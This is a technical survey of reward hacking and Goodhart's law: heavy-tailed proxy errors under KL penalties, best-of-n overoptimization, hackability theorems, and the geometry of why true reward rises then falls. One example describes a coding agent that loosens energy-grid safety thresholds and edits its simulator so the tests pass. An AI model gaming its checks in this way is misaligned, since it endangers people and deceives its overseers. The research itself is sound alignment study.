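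Raising the mean by $c$ using outcomes near $t$ requires giving those outcomes a probability of about $c/t$, and the resulting KL divergence is at most about $\frac{c}{t} \cdot \left(-\log \Pr(X > t)\right)$. This bound approaches zero as $t$ increases if $-\log \Pr(X > t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, as it does for a heavy tail. With an exponential tail, the two grow at the same rate, so the bound does not shrink. Raising the mean of an exponential distribution from 1 to 21 requires a KL divergence of at least 17 nats.

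The second theorem shows that when the tails are light, a limit on KL limits the mean, and the change in the mean goes to zero as the KL does.

The third theorem extends the first to language models. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each choice fully determines the next state, and the reward depends only on the finished text. One can therefore reweight whole responses by their reward, as in the example, and then work out the token probabilities that produce the new weights. Responses with equal reward keep their relative probabilities, so the reweighting adds no KL beyond what the change in the distribution of rewards requires.

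Together, these results imply what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If proxy reward is heavy-tailed and true reward is light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy return and almost no KL divergence from the base policy. By the second theorem, such a small divergence can hardly change the true return, so it ends up no higher than the base policy's. This argument doesn't require true reward and error to be independent. If true reward is also heavy-tailed, the true return is no longer guaranteed to stay close to the base policy's, and it could even go to minus infinity, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the same results.

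### Existence is not discovery

The theorems prove that these policies exist but not that training finds them. In the example, the base policy produces an outcome above 10,000 only about once in 100 million responses. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what it samples, so it would need luck or a series of smaller steps to find such outcomes. Other policies with high proxy return move far from the base policy and may also have high true return. Kwa and colleagues think that with a plain KL penalty, proxy return and KL would more likely both grow very large, in which case true reward could also grow.

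They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL at a fixed value. They argue informally that a policy can then increase its proxy return by making its rare exploits more extreme. This adds little KL, which the policy can offset by giving up some ordinary quality.

The result does not hold if the reward of each response is bounded. A KL divergence of $d$ nats can move at most $\sqrt{d/2}$ of the total probability, so 0.0105 nats can change the mean of a bounded reward by at most about 7% of its range. Every language model with a maximum output length has finitely many possible outputs, and therefore a highest possible reward, but Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it follows a heavy tail up to sufficiently large values.

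Limiting rewards can cause other problems. A stock-trading agent rewarded on clipped profits would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. Squashing the policy's average reward, instead of the reward for each response, still lets rare, enormous scores raise that average with almost no change to the policy. A bounded proxy can also fail under strong optimization, as happened with the process reward model that Tiwari and colleagues tested.

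### What light-tailed error allows

The fourth theorem shows that true return grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens, provided that true reward and error are independent and light-tailed, true reward has no upper limit, and proxy reward has a continuous distribution.

With normal errors, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{P/\beta}$, where $P = T + Z$ is the sum of true reward and error. This factor equals $e^{T/\beta} e^{Z/\beta}$. Because the error is independent of true reward, $e^{Z/\beta}$ has the same average at every level of true reward, and it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. True reward is therefore the same as if the developer had optimized it directly with the same penalty. The error increases the KL divergence but does not reduce true reward.

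With a heavy-tailed error, the average of $e^{Z/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so the argument fails. No optimal policy exists, because by the first theorem there is always another policy with higher proxy return and negligible KL.

KL is not the source of the trouble, since keeping only the responses with proxy reward above a threshold $t$ leads to the same division. A response with true reward 1 clears the threshold if its error exceeds $t - 1$, while one with true reward 0 needs an error above $t$. How much better the first response's chances are depends on the tail:

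- If the error's tail is $1/t^2$, the advantage is a factor of 1.23 at $t$ = 10 and 1.002 at $t$ = 1,000.
- If the tail is exponential with mean 1, the factor is always $e$, about 2.7.
- If the error is normal with standard deviation 1, the factor is about 110 at $t$ = 5 and 15,000 at $t$ = 10.

Suppose that half of all responses have true reward 1 and the other half 0. Selection with each kind of error then gives these averages:

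| Share of responses kept | True reward, normal error | True reward, exponential error | True reward, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 62.5% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.505 |

The power-law proxy is the best of the three under mild selection because most of its errors are close to their minimum of 1. Someone who tested the proxies only under mild selection would therefore favor the one that loses nearly all its gain as selection gets stronger.

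Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that this pattern holds generally when true reward is bounded and error is independent. As best-of-$n$ sampling uses more draws, true reward approaches its maximum with normal errors, levels off with exponential errors, and returns to the base policy's average with heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that unbounded true reward returns to its base average if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, and grows without bound if the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential.

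True reward may fall back only after an impractically large number of draws. Gui and colleagues simulated Student's $t$ errors, which have power-law tails that get thinner as a parameter called the degrees of freedom increases. With 6 degrees of freedom or fewer, true reward turned down within 512 draws at every correlation they tried. With 30, it was still rising at 512, although by the theorem it must eventually fall back. A higher correlation between proxy and true reward made the downturn later and milder but could not prevent it.

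### Weak and strong effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also treat the proxy as the sum of goal and error, but examine the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options. They call a Goodhart effect weak if further optimization is useless and strong if it is harmful. With a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error, the correlation reaches zero at some threshold, and the average goal stays constant beyond it. With a power-law error, the correlation becomes negative, and the average goal rises, then falls sharply and returns to its starting value.

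The correlation is negative because a power-law error that exceeds a given amount tends to overshoot it in proportion to that amount. With the tail $1/t^2$, errors above $x$ average $2x$. To clear a threshold of 10, a response with true reward 0 needs an error above 10, and its proxy reward then averages 20. A response with true reward 1 needs an error above only 9, and its proxy reward then averages 1 + 18 = 19. Among responses that clear the threshold, the worse ones therefore score higher on average.

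When errors are normally distributed, the correlation between learned and true rewards goes to zero very slowly, and the true reward keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also derive a rough rule from the power-law case that selecting a share smaller than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between proxy and goal. By this rule, keeping fewer than 14% of options can be counterproductive even at a correlation of 0.99, and keeping the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too strict when the goal also has a long tail. In one of their examples, goal and error both follow power laws, with a heavier tail for the error, and the harm begins only around the top one in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation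 at the top approaches 1, because extreme scores then mostly come from extremely good options.

Their numerical results for log-normal errors suggest that the goal rises, falls and then rises above its first peak, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Gui and colleagues prove that the goal eventually returns to its average for a class of errors that includes log-normal ones, so a second rise could not last.

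### Errors that depend on the true reward

The favorable results require the error to be independent of true reward, even when the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. The highest proxy rewards come almost entirely from responses in the middle range, since only they have errors, so true reward cannot keep growing. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because a higher true reward still helps a response in that range clear the threshold.

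Optimizing a proxy can also leave true reward lower than it would be with no optimization. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normal but their spread varies with true reward, very strong selection converges on the level of true reward where the spread is widest. In simulations where worse responses had wider errors, best-of-$n$ could end up below random choice, and true reward eventually fell as $n$ grew even for one proxy that ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail for worse options. Maximizing the proxy then drives the goal to minus infinity.

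When the error and the goal are dependent, an error with a lighter tail can do more harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze a power-law error that tends to be large when the goal is small. Optimization drives the goal to its minimum of zero, and it does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. But in their case with normal distributions, the goal keeps rising whatever its correlation with the error, as long as the goal varies more than the error.

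For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-$n$ as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Let both groups have normally distributed scores, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises and eventually falls to zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

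$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If correct answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1 compared with 1.25 for wrong answers, the best-scoring wrong answer overtakes the best-scoring correct one at about 3,000 draws. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, this happens at only about 7 draws.

Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization, even though the tails of open reward models look light and light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward should not cause it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that real errors depend on true reward, because optimizing for large errors may also activate features that people dislike. They concede that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy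 tails in the open ones too.

### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and 16,000 shorter sequences that Llama 7B-chat generated. The Pythia-based model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on generated text. Starling's scores on random text had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the plots were inconclusive about whether that tail was heavy in the strict sense.

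Random sampling rarely reaches extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by only 0.026. For the same KL divergence, keeping only the top one in 630,000 of Llama's own responses would raise the reward far more. Catastrophic Goodhart requires the opposite, extreme reward gains for very little KL divergence.

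A light-tailed proxy reward suggests that the error is also light-tailed, since a heavy-tailed error would need a heavy-tailed true reward whose extremes happened to cancel it. But a sample provides evidence only about the range it covers. Suppose that one response in a million has a reward drawn from the $1/t^2$ distribution, and all others have normal rewards. This mixture is heavy-tailed, but a sample of 30,000 has only a 3% chance of containing even one of the rare responses, and that response's score would probably be unremarkable. To raise the probability of rewards above 10,000 to 0.001, the policy now needs a KL divergence of 0.024 nats instead of 0.0105, which is little more than double even though the heavy-tailed responses are a million times rarer. The search was also inconclusive, because it covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

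Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested them on toxicity scores rather than reward model scores. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's input seemed to change the tail index, a standard measure of heaviness, by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Detecting a difference of 0.1 requires at least 1,570 observations in the tail, or about 31,000 outputs if the tail is the top 5%. With the same cutoff, the 16,000 generated sequences in the Starling test would supply 800 tail observations.

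Newer reward models show similar results. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) drew 5,000 completions from each of several partial solutions to competition problems and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2. The bulk of the scores was often skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. They take this as a sign that wrong answers may dominate among the highest scores. This is weak evidence by itself, because very low scores for terrible answers also increase the variance.

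Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, created heavy tails artificially to study them in training. In one case, they stretched the scores without changing their order. Such a transformation does not affect accuracy in held-out comparisons or which response best-of-$n$ picks, but it can turn a light tail into a heavy one and so change what a KL penalty allows. High accuracy in comparisons is therefore no evidence of a light tail. The meaning of "heavy tail" also varies between papers. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, work with rewards between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum.

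Best-of-$n$ depends on how good the top-ranked responses are, which can't be determined from the shape of the score distribution. Gui and colleagues checked 13 reward models on five tasks with known correct answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, responses in the top eighth by score were correct less often than average, and all six involved writing code. One of the six used a 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model, from the family whose scores had looked light-tailed. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32, instead of a random one, lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points.

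The spread of the top scores poorly predicted where limiting $n$ would help. Ordinary accuracy at ranking correct answers above wrong ones predicted it almost as well as a direct check of the top-scoring responses. But Gui and colleagues prove that a pool of responses cannot rule out a downturn at any $n$ larger than the pool, which here held 32 responses.

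## Can any imperfect reward be optimized without limit?

So far, whether strong optimization improves the true return has depended on how a proxy's errors are distributed, which developers rarely know. An imperfect proxy would still be safe to optimize if no change of policy could raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Skalse and colleagues asked when such proxies exist. They made no assumption about how training moves from one policy to another, because this is hard to predict in reinforcement learning.

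### The cleaning robot

In the paper's main example, a household robot can clean any combination of three rooms (attic, bedroom and kitchen) and gets a separate reward for each. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 3, but the designer overlooks the differences and sets a proxy reward of 1 for every room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then gets a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 3. A robot that switches from the kitchen to the other two rooms therefore gains proxy reward and loses true reward.

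This reversal makes the pair of rewards hackable. In general, a pair is hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ on which true return $J_0$ and proxy return $J_1$ disagree:

$$J_0(\pi) > J_0(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi').$$

Otherwise the pair is unhackable, which means the proxy may rate two policies equally when their true rewards differ, but it never reverses their order. If the kitchen is worth 2 instead of 3, the same proxy is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 together and no single room is worth more than 2.

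A proxy that omits rooms may or may not be hackable. If every room is truly worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are truly worth 2.

The unhackable proxies here are safe only because the robot doesn't randomize. Suppose the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6, and otherwise does nothing, has an expected proxy reward of 1.2 and an expected true reward of 1.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 1 and 2, so it scores lower on the proxy but higher on the true reward.

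### Why the rewards must rank all policies alike

A reward is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same return, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies identically, including ties. A subset of policies is open if any small enough change to the action probabilities of a policy in it gives another policy in the subset. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open subset, any two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable on the set are equivalent on it. The theorem holds in any decision process with finitely many states and actions in which every state is reachable.

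The proof is easiest if an agent can choose randomly between two policies before a run and follow that choice throughout. Suppose that two rewards are non-trivial and unhackable. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. Let $\pi_\lambda$ follow the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. Its return under each reward rises steadily with $\lambda$, so any policy $\pi$ has the same true return as one mixture $\pi_\alpha$ and the same proxy return as one mixture $\pi_\beta$. If $\alpha < \beta$, a mixture between the two has a higher true return than $\pi$ and a lower proxy return, which would make the pair hackable. The case $\alpha > \beta$ leads to the same contradiction. So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and both rewards rank policies by this number.

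Ordinary policies choose afresh at every step, so they can't commit to a coin toss. In a hallway, an agent that mixes "always go left" and "always go right" at each step wanders about instead of picking an end. For these policies, the proof uses occupancy measures:

1. If a policy takes every action with positive probability, we can recover its action probabilities from its occupancy measure by dividing $\eta(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$. An open set of policies therefore corresponds to an open set of occupancy measures.
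2. Pick a point inside that set. Because return is linear in the occupancy measure, the points with the same true return form a flat surface through it, and so do the points with the same proxy return.
3. If these surfaces differ, they cross, and between them lies a wedge where true return is higher and proxy return is lower. Some policies in the set fall inside the wedge, so the pair is hackable.
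4. For an unhackable pair, the surfaces must therefore coincide. By linearity, all other surfaces of equal return are parallel to them, so the two rewards agree about ties everywhere. Since they never reverse a pair, they rank all policies alike.

The wedge also shows how large the disagreement is. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the unit vectors along which true and proxy return rise fastest, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. Moving in the direction $u_0 - u_1$ changes true return in proportion to $1 - \cos\theta$ and proxy return in proportion to $-(1 - \cos\theta)$, so true return rises and proxy return falls unless $\theta = 0$. When $\theta$ is one degree, though, a step in this direction raises true return by only 0.9% as much as a step of the same length along $u_0$.

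Two different functions can be unhackable if their values need not be averaged. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later post on the same results, gives the example of $\max(x, 0)$ and $\tanh x$, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The first function gives the same value to all negative numbers and the second doesn't, but they never put two numbers in opposite orders. They can disagree once values are averaged. A coin toss between −2 and 1 averages 0.5 under the first function and −0.10 under the second, while a certain 0 gives 0 under both, so only the first ranks the coin toss higher. Expected return is an average, so a proxy cannot safely ignore distinctions in this way.

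Linearity makes the proof simple, but the result doesn't need it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general theorem that also covers errors in a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. Return is not linear in those responses, so the proof instead uses the fact that return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. This means that two returns that always rise together in a small region must rank policies alike everywhere.

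Reversals also happen among nearly optimal policies, not only among poor ones that training would never produce. This is because the set of nearly optimal policies also contains an open subset, since slightly changing a good policy's action probabilities changes its return only slightly. Suppose again that the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 and the proxy gives 1 for each. Cleaning everything is best under both rewards. A robot that skips the kitchen 10% of the time has a proxy return of 2.90 and a true return of 4.30. One that skips the attic 11% of the time has a proxy return of 2.89 and a true return of 4.39. Dividing both percentages by 1,000 keeps the reversal but makes it 1,000 times smaller.

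The theorem also covers policies that are nearly deterministic or close to a base policy, so limiting KL divergence can't make a hackable proxy unhackable, though it can reduce the harm.

### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies, which contain no open subset. For any true reward and nearly any finite set, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative without passing through a trivial reward. Some policies must reverse order during this change, and they must tie before they reverse. The proxy is the reward at the first change in the ranking, before any pair has reversed.

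The robot with true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 3 has eight deterministic policies. Lowering the kitchen's reward from 3 to 2.5 makes the kitchen tie with the attic and bedroom together but leaves every other comparison between policies unchanged, so 1, 1.5 and 2.5 make an unhackable proxy. At 2.4, the proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, which reverses their true order.

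Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy a simplification, because it creates new ties but keeps all the old ones. A simplification doesn't always exist, since one tie can force others. To make "clean everything" tie with "clean everything except the attic", the designer must set the attic's reward to zero, and then any other two combinations that differ only in the attic also tie.

The original theorem required only that two of the policies have different occupancy measures, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this isn't enough. If all the occupancy measures lie on one straight line, a non-trivial reward can only rank them in one order or its reverse, so two such rewards that are not equivalent must be opposites. The theorem holds once this case is excluded.

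The positive result has little practical use. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* explains that the proxy is essentially a slightly altered copy of the true reward. In the robot example, finding the safe value of 2.5 required knowing the other rooms' true rewards. Language models also sample their words at random, so their policies don't form a finite set.

### Is hackability too strict?

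A learned reward will almost never rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, so the theorem implies that practically every reward model is hackable, including the good ones. Hackability therefore can't help a developer choose between two reward models.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts reversals of any size, and it counts excellent behavior that happens to have a low proxy reward, even if training would never find it. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who built flawed proxies by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings, though the other four proxies were presumably hackable too.

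One remedy is to apply the definition to fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only the proxy's optimal policy with a reference policy. The pair of rewards is then hackable only if optimizing the proxy yields a lower true return than the reference policy does, which is much closer to what a developer wants to know.

Another remedy is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for learned models of the environment, by counting a reversal only if the difference in return exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$ under both models. The same idea applies to rewards. If the proxy is within $d$ of the true reward for every state and action, the two returns of any policy differ by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$, so no reversal can exceed that amount under both rewards. For $d$ = 0.01 and $\gamma$ = 0.99, the limit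 is 1 point, while returns can reach 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. But this bound requires the error to be small everywhere, including in states that the base policy never visits.

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ matters because small errors can accumulate. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the final goal earns a large reward $M$, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy also gives $M/20$ for each step spent at an intermediate goal, which is useful only for reaching the final one. If each trip to the final goal takes 1,000 steps, the agent earns about $M/1000$ per step by making these trips and $M/20$ per step by waiting at the intermediate goal. The best policy under the proxy therefore waits there forever and never reaches the final goal, even though the error is only 5% of the largest reward.

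Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be safely optimized. They recommend training a policy on such rewards in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment. This is good advice even if their definition of hackability is too strict, because testing the optimized policy checks behavior that optimization has actually produced.

### When a missing feature makes harm certain

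Proving that harm will happen requires stronger assumptions about the proxy and the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that leave out some of the things people care about. Their model assumes the following:

- A list of features describes the world, and the true reward rises with each of them.
- Resources are limited. Every feature has a cost, which rises as the feature increases, and only states within the budget are possible.
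- Each feature has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy rises with every feature it includes, but it omits at least one.
- The system moves continuously through possible states and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.
- Returns diminish. As a feature increases, the true reward gained per unit of resources keeps shrinking toward zero. True reward and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per feature, and the marginal cost of a feature never falls below some positive amount.

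Under these assumptions, optimization eventually pushes true reward below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. If an omitted feature is above its minimum, the system can raise proxy reward by lowering that feature slightly and using the freed resources for one that the proxy includes. The system therefore stops only when every omitted feature is at its minimum.

Take two features, engagement $x$ and well-being $y$, with the budget $x + y \leq 0$, where 0 is the starting level of each. Let the true reward be $2 - e^{-x} - e^{-y}$ and the proxy $x$. The true reward starts at 0, its highest possible value. Maximizing the proxy drives well-being to its minimum:

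| Lowest possible well-being | Final engagement | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| −3 | 3 | −18.1 |
| −10 | 10 | −22,024 |

In the last row, the extra engagement adds less than one point to the true reward, and the lost well-being subtracts more than 22,000.

Without diminishing returns, the loss can disappear. If the true reward were $x + y$, trading well-being for engagement would leave it at 0 forever. The loss is also limited if the omitted feature can only get slightly worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every incomplete proxy risks unlimited loss if and only if, for every level of true reward, the possible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded region.

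A proxy can pass a validation test perfectly and still fail in this way. Suppose the test states don't use the whole budget, and engagement and well-being are equal in each of them. The proxy then ranks every pair of test states correctly, because the two features rise together. Once the budget runs out, engagement can increase only if well-being decreases.

Reward models score whole responses, so they may give every feature at least some weight. The theorem would then not apply to them, but they could still be unsafe. If the proxy were $x + 0.01y$, where $x$ is engagement and $y$ is well-being, moving one unit from well-being to engagement would still raise the proxy by 0.99, so optimization would lead to the same outcome.

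Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the loss. The system could hold every omitted feature constant, which is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. Or people could keep updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. Updating works if the system changes the world slowly enough and reduces omitted features only as much as it must to increase the proxy.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

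Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask instead how much a designer would have to communicate to make a proxy safe. In their model, the environment determines how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. They call the true reward, which lies between −1 and 1, consequentialist because it depends only on the outcome and not on how it came about. The designer fixes the proxy without knowing the environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and selects the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

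Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first, $V_0$, is the best expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network just falls over, which is useless but harmless. The second, $\bar V$, is the best expected true reward from fully optimizing a reward that contains no information about what people want. A very capable robot that maximizes such a reward is much more dangerous, because it may rearrange the world for a pointless purpose. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where $\bar V$ is close to zero and $V_0$ is well above it. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a chosen threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

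Suppose that an outcome has true reward 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. Each outcome is safe with probability $p$ and achievable in the actual environment with probability $q$, all independently. The agent picks the highest-ranked outcome that it can achieve, and on average it must go through $1/q$ outcomes to find one. The designer couldn't know which outcome this would be, so a large share of roughly the top $1/q$ outcomes must be safe. Because the outcomes are independent, knowing that one is safe says nothing about the others, and the information needed for each adds up. To reach an expected true reward of at least $V^\dagger$, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

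$$\frac{1}{q}\left[V^\dagger \log_2 \frac{V^\dagger}{p} + (1 - V^\dagger)\log_2 \frac{1 - V^\dagger}{1 - p}\right].$$

If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the threshold is 0.5, the bracket is about 4 bits. If each outcome is also achievable in only one environment in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. A pairwise comparison provides at most one bit, so supplying that information through comparisons alone would take billions of them. But reward models that start from a pretrained language model also draw on a vast amount of text, and any information in that text about what people want counts toward the total.

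Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could patch either flaw once it was noticed, but could not list every possible flaw in advance. The researchers estimate that specifying a single outcome, which is a whole history of prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

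The general theorem keeps several of the toy example's conditions. The rewards of different outcomes must be independent and identically distributed, and they must not depend on what is achievable. The bound is large only if every outcome is unlikely to be achievable. Independence between outcomes is the least realistic condition, because it means nothing learned about one outcome applies to any other, and people train reward models to generalize.

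A second theorem allows some generalization by putting outcomes into groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group. The bound then depends on how often the agent can achieve at least one outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same environments. But if a group held 10 billion outcomes, each achievable independently with a chance of one in a billion, the agent could achieve at least one of them 99.995% of the time. This would remove the factor of a billion and reduce the bound to about 4 bits. The case for catastrophe therefore depends heavily on whether a proxy can identify broad kinds of safe outcome that are achievable in almost any environment.

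Even a proxy with very little information can be useful if the optimization is weak enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive number of bits, some proxy with at most that much information gives an expected true reward above $V_0$ at some level of optimization pressure. This requires only that the best uninformed policies, which look equally good in advance, sometimes turn out to differ in true reward. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right level of pressure.

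## Why does true reward often rise and then fall?

If a pair of rewards is hackable, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. But training may never make that change, or may make it only near the end, so predicting when harm occurs requires following the path that training takes. Karwowski and colleagues did this for decision processes with finitely many states and actions, and found a geometric reason why true return often rises and then falls.

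### Rewards as directions

The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and a deterministic policy at each corner. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the polytope has $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions. For example, 10 states and 4 actions give 30 dimensions and up to about a million corners. Each face consists of policies that never take a particular action in a particular state.

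Each reward is a direction in which return rises fastest, but part of a reward vector may point out of the space that contains the polytope. This part has no effect on how policies rank, and it is exactly what potential shaping can add or remove. Karwowski and colleagues therefore project both rewards onto the polytope's space, with a projection $M$, and measure the angle $\theta$ between the results:

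$$\cos\theta = \frac{MR_0 \cdot MR_1}{\|MR_0\|\,\|MR_1\|}.$$

At an angle of 0°, the true reward $R_0$ and the proxy $R_1$ rank all policies the same way, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders.

Suppose that training moves the policy in whatever direction raises proxy return fastest, which is called steepest ascent. Inside the polytope, this is the proxy reward's direction. If $\theta$ is less than 90°, true return also rises, by $\cos\theta$ times as much as it would if the policy moved the same distance in the true reward's direction. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope. It then follows the face in the direction that raises proxy return fastest, and true return may rise or fall. The path turns again at each new face until no available direction raises proxy return.

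### An example with three actions

In a decision process with one state, one decision and three actions, the occupancy measure is just the list of action probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle. Suppose the proxy rewards are (3, 2, −5) and the true rewards are (−1, 4, −3). The projection here subtracts the average, which leaves both lists unchanged because each sums to zero. Their dot product is −3 + 8 + 15 = 20, and their lengths are $\sqrt{38}$ and $\sqrt{26}$. The cosine of the angle between them is $20/\sqrt{38 \cdot 26} \approx 0.64$, so the angle is 50.5°. This cosine is also the correlation between the two rewards over the three actions.

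Both returns are 0 at the uniform policy. From there, steepest ascent changes the probabilities in proportion to (3, 2, −5), so action 3 loses probability and the other two gain it. Action 3's probability reaches zero at the policy (8/15, 7/15, 0). After that, the only way to raise proxy return is to move probability from action 2 to action 1.

| Point on the path | Action probabilities | Proxy return | True return | Correlation under this policy |
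|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Halfway to the first boundary | 0.43, 0.40, 0.17 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| First boundary | 0.53, 0.47, 0 | 2.53 | 1.33 | −1.00 |
| Proxy optimum | 1, 0, 0 | 3.00 | −1.00 | undefined |

The early gains come from avoiding action 3, which has the lowest value under both rewards. After that, the policy can only choose between actions 1 and 2, and the one with the higher proxy reward has the lower true reward. As proxy return rises by its last 0.47 points, true return falls by 2.33 points.

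The correlation between the learned and true rewards falls before true return does. Over the actions the policy takes, the correlation drops from 0.64 to −1 before the first boundary, while true return rises throughout. The angle between the rewards stays at 50.5° because it doesn't depend on the policy.

True return can also rise steadily with the same angle between the rewards. Reflecting the true reward across the proxy's direction gives roughly (4.16, −1.89, −2.26), which has the same length and the same angle to the proxy. Return under this reward also reaches 1.33 at the first boundary, but then rises to 4.16 at the proxy optimum. A developer who knew the proxy and the angle exactly still couldn't tell which of the two rewards was the true one.

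### When a turn lowers true return

Whether true return can fall at a boundary depends on how directly the path runs into it. According to Karwowski and colleagues, true return can fall along the face only if $\theta$ is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and the perpendicular to the face. In the example, the angle to the perpendicular is 6.6°, so the path hits the boundary almost head-on. The boundary then blocks nearly all of the proxy's push, and the little that remains can easily lower true return.

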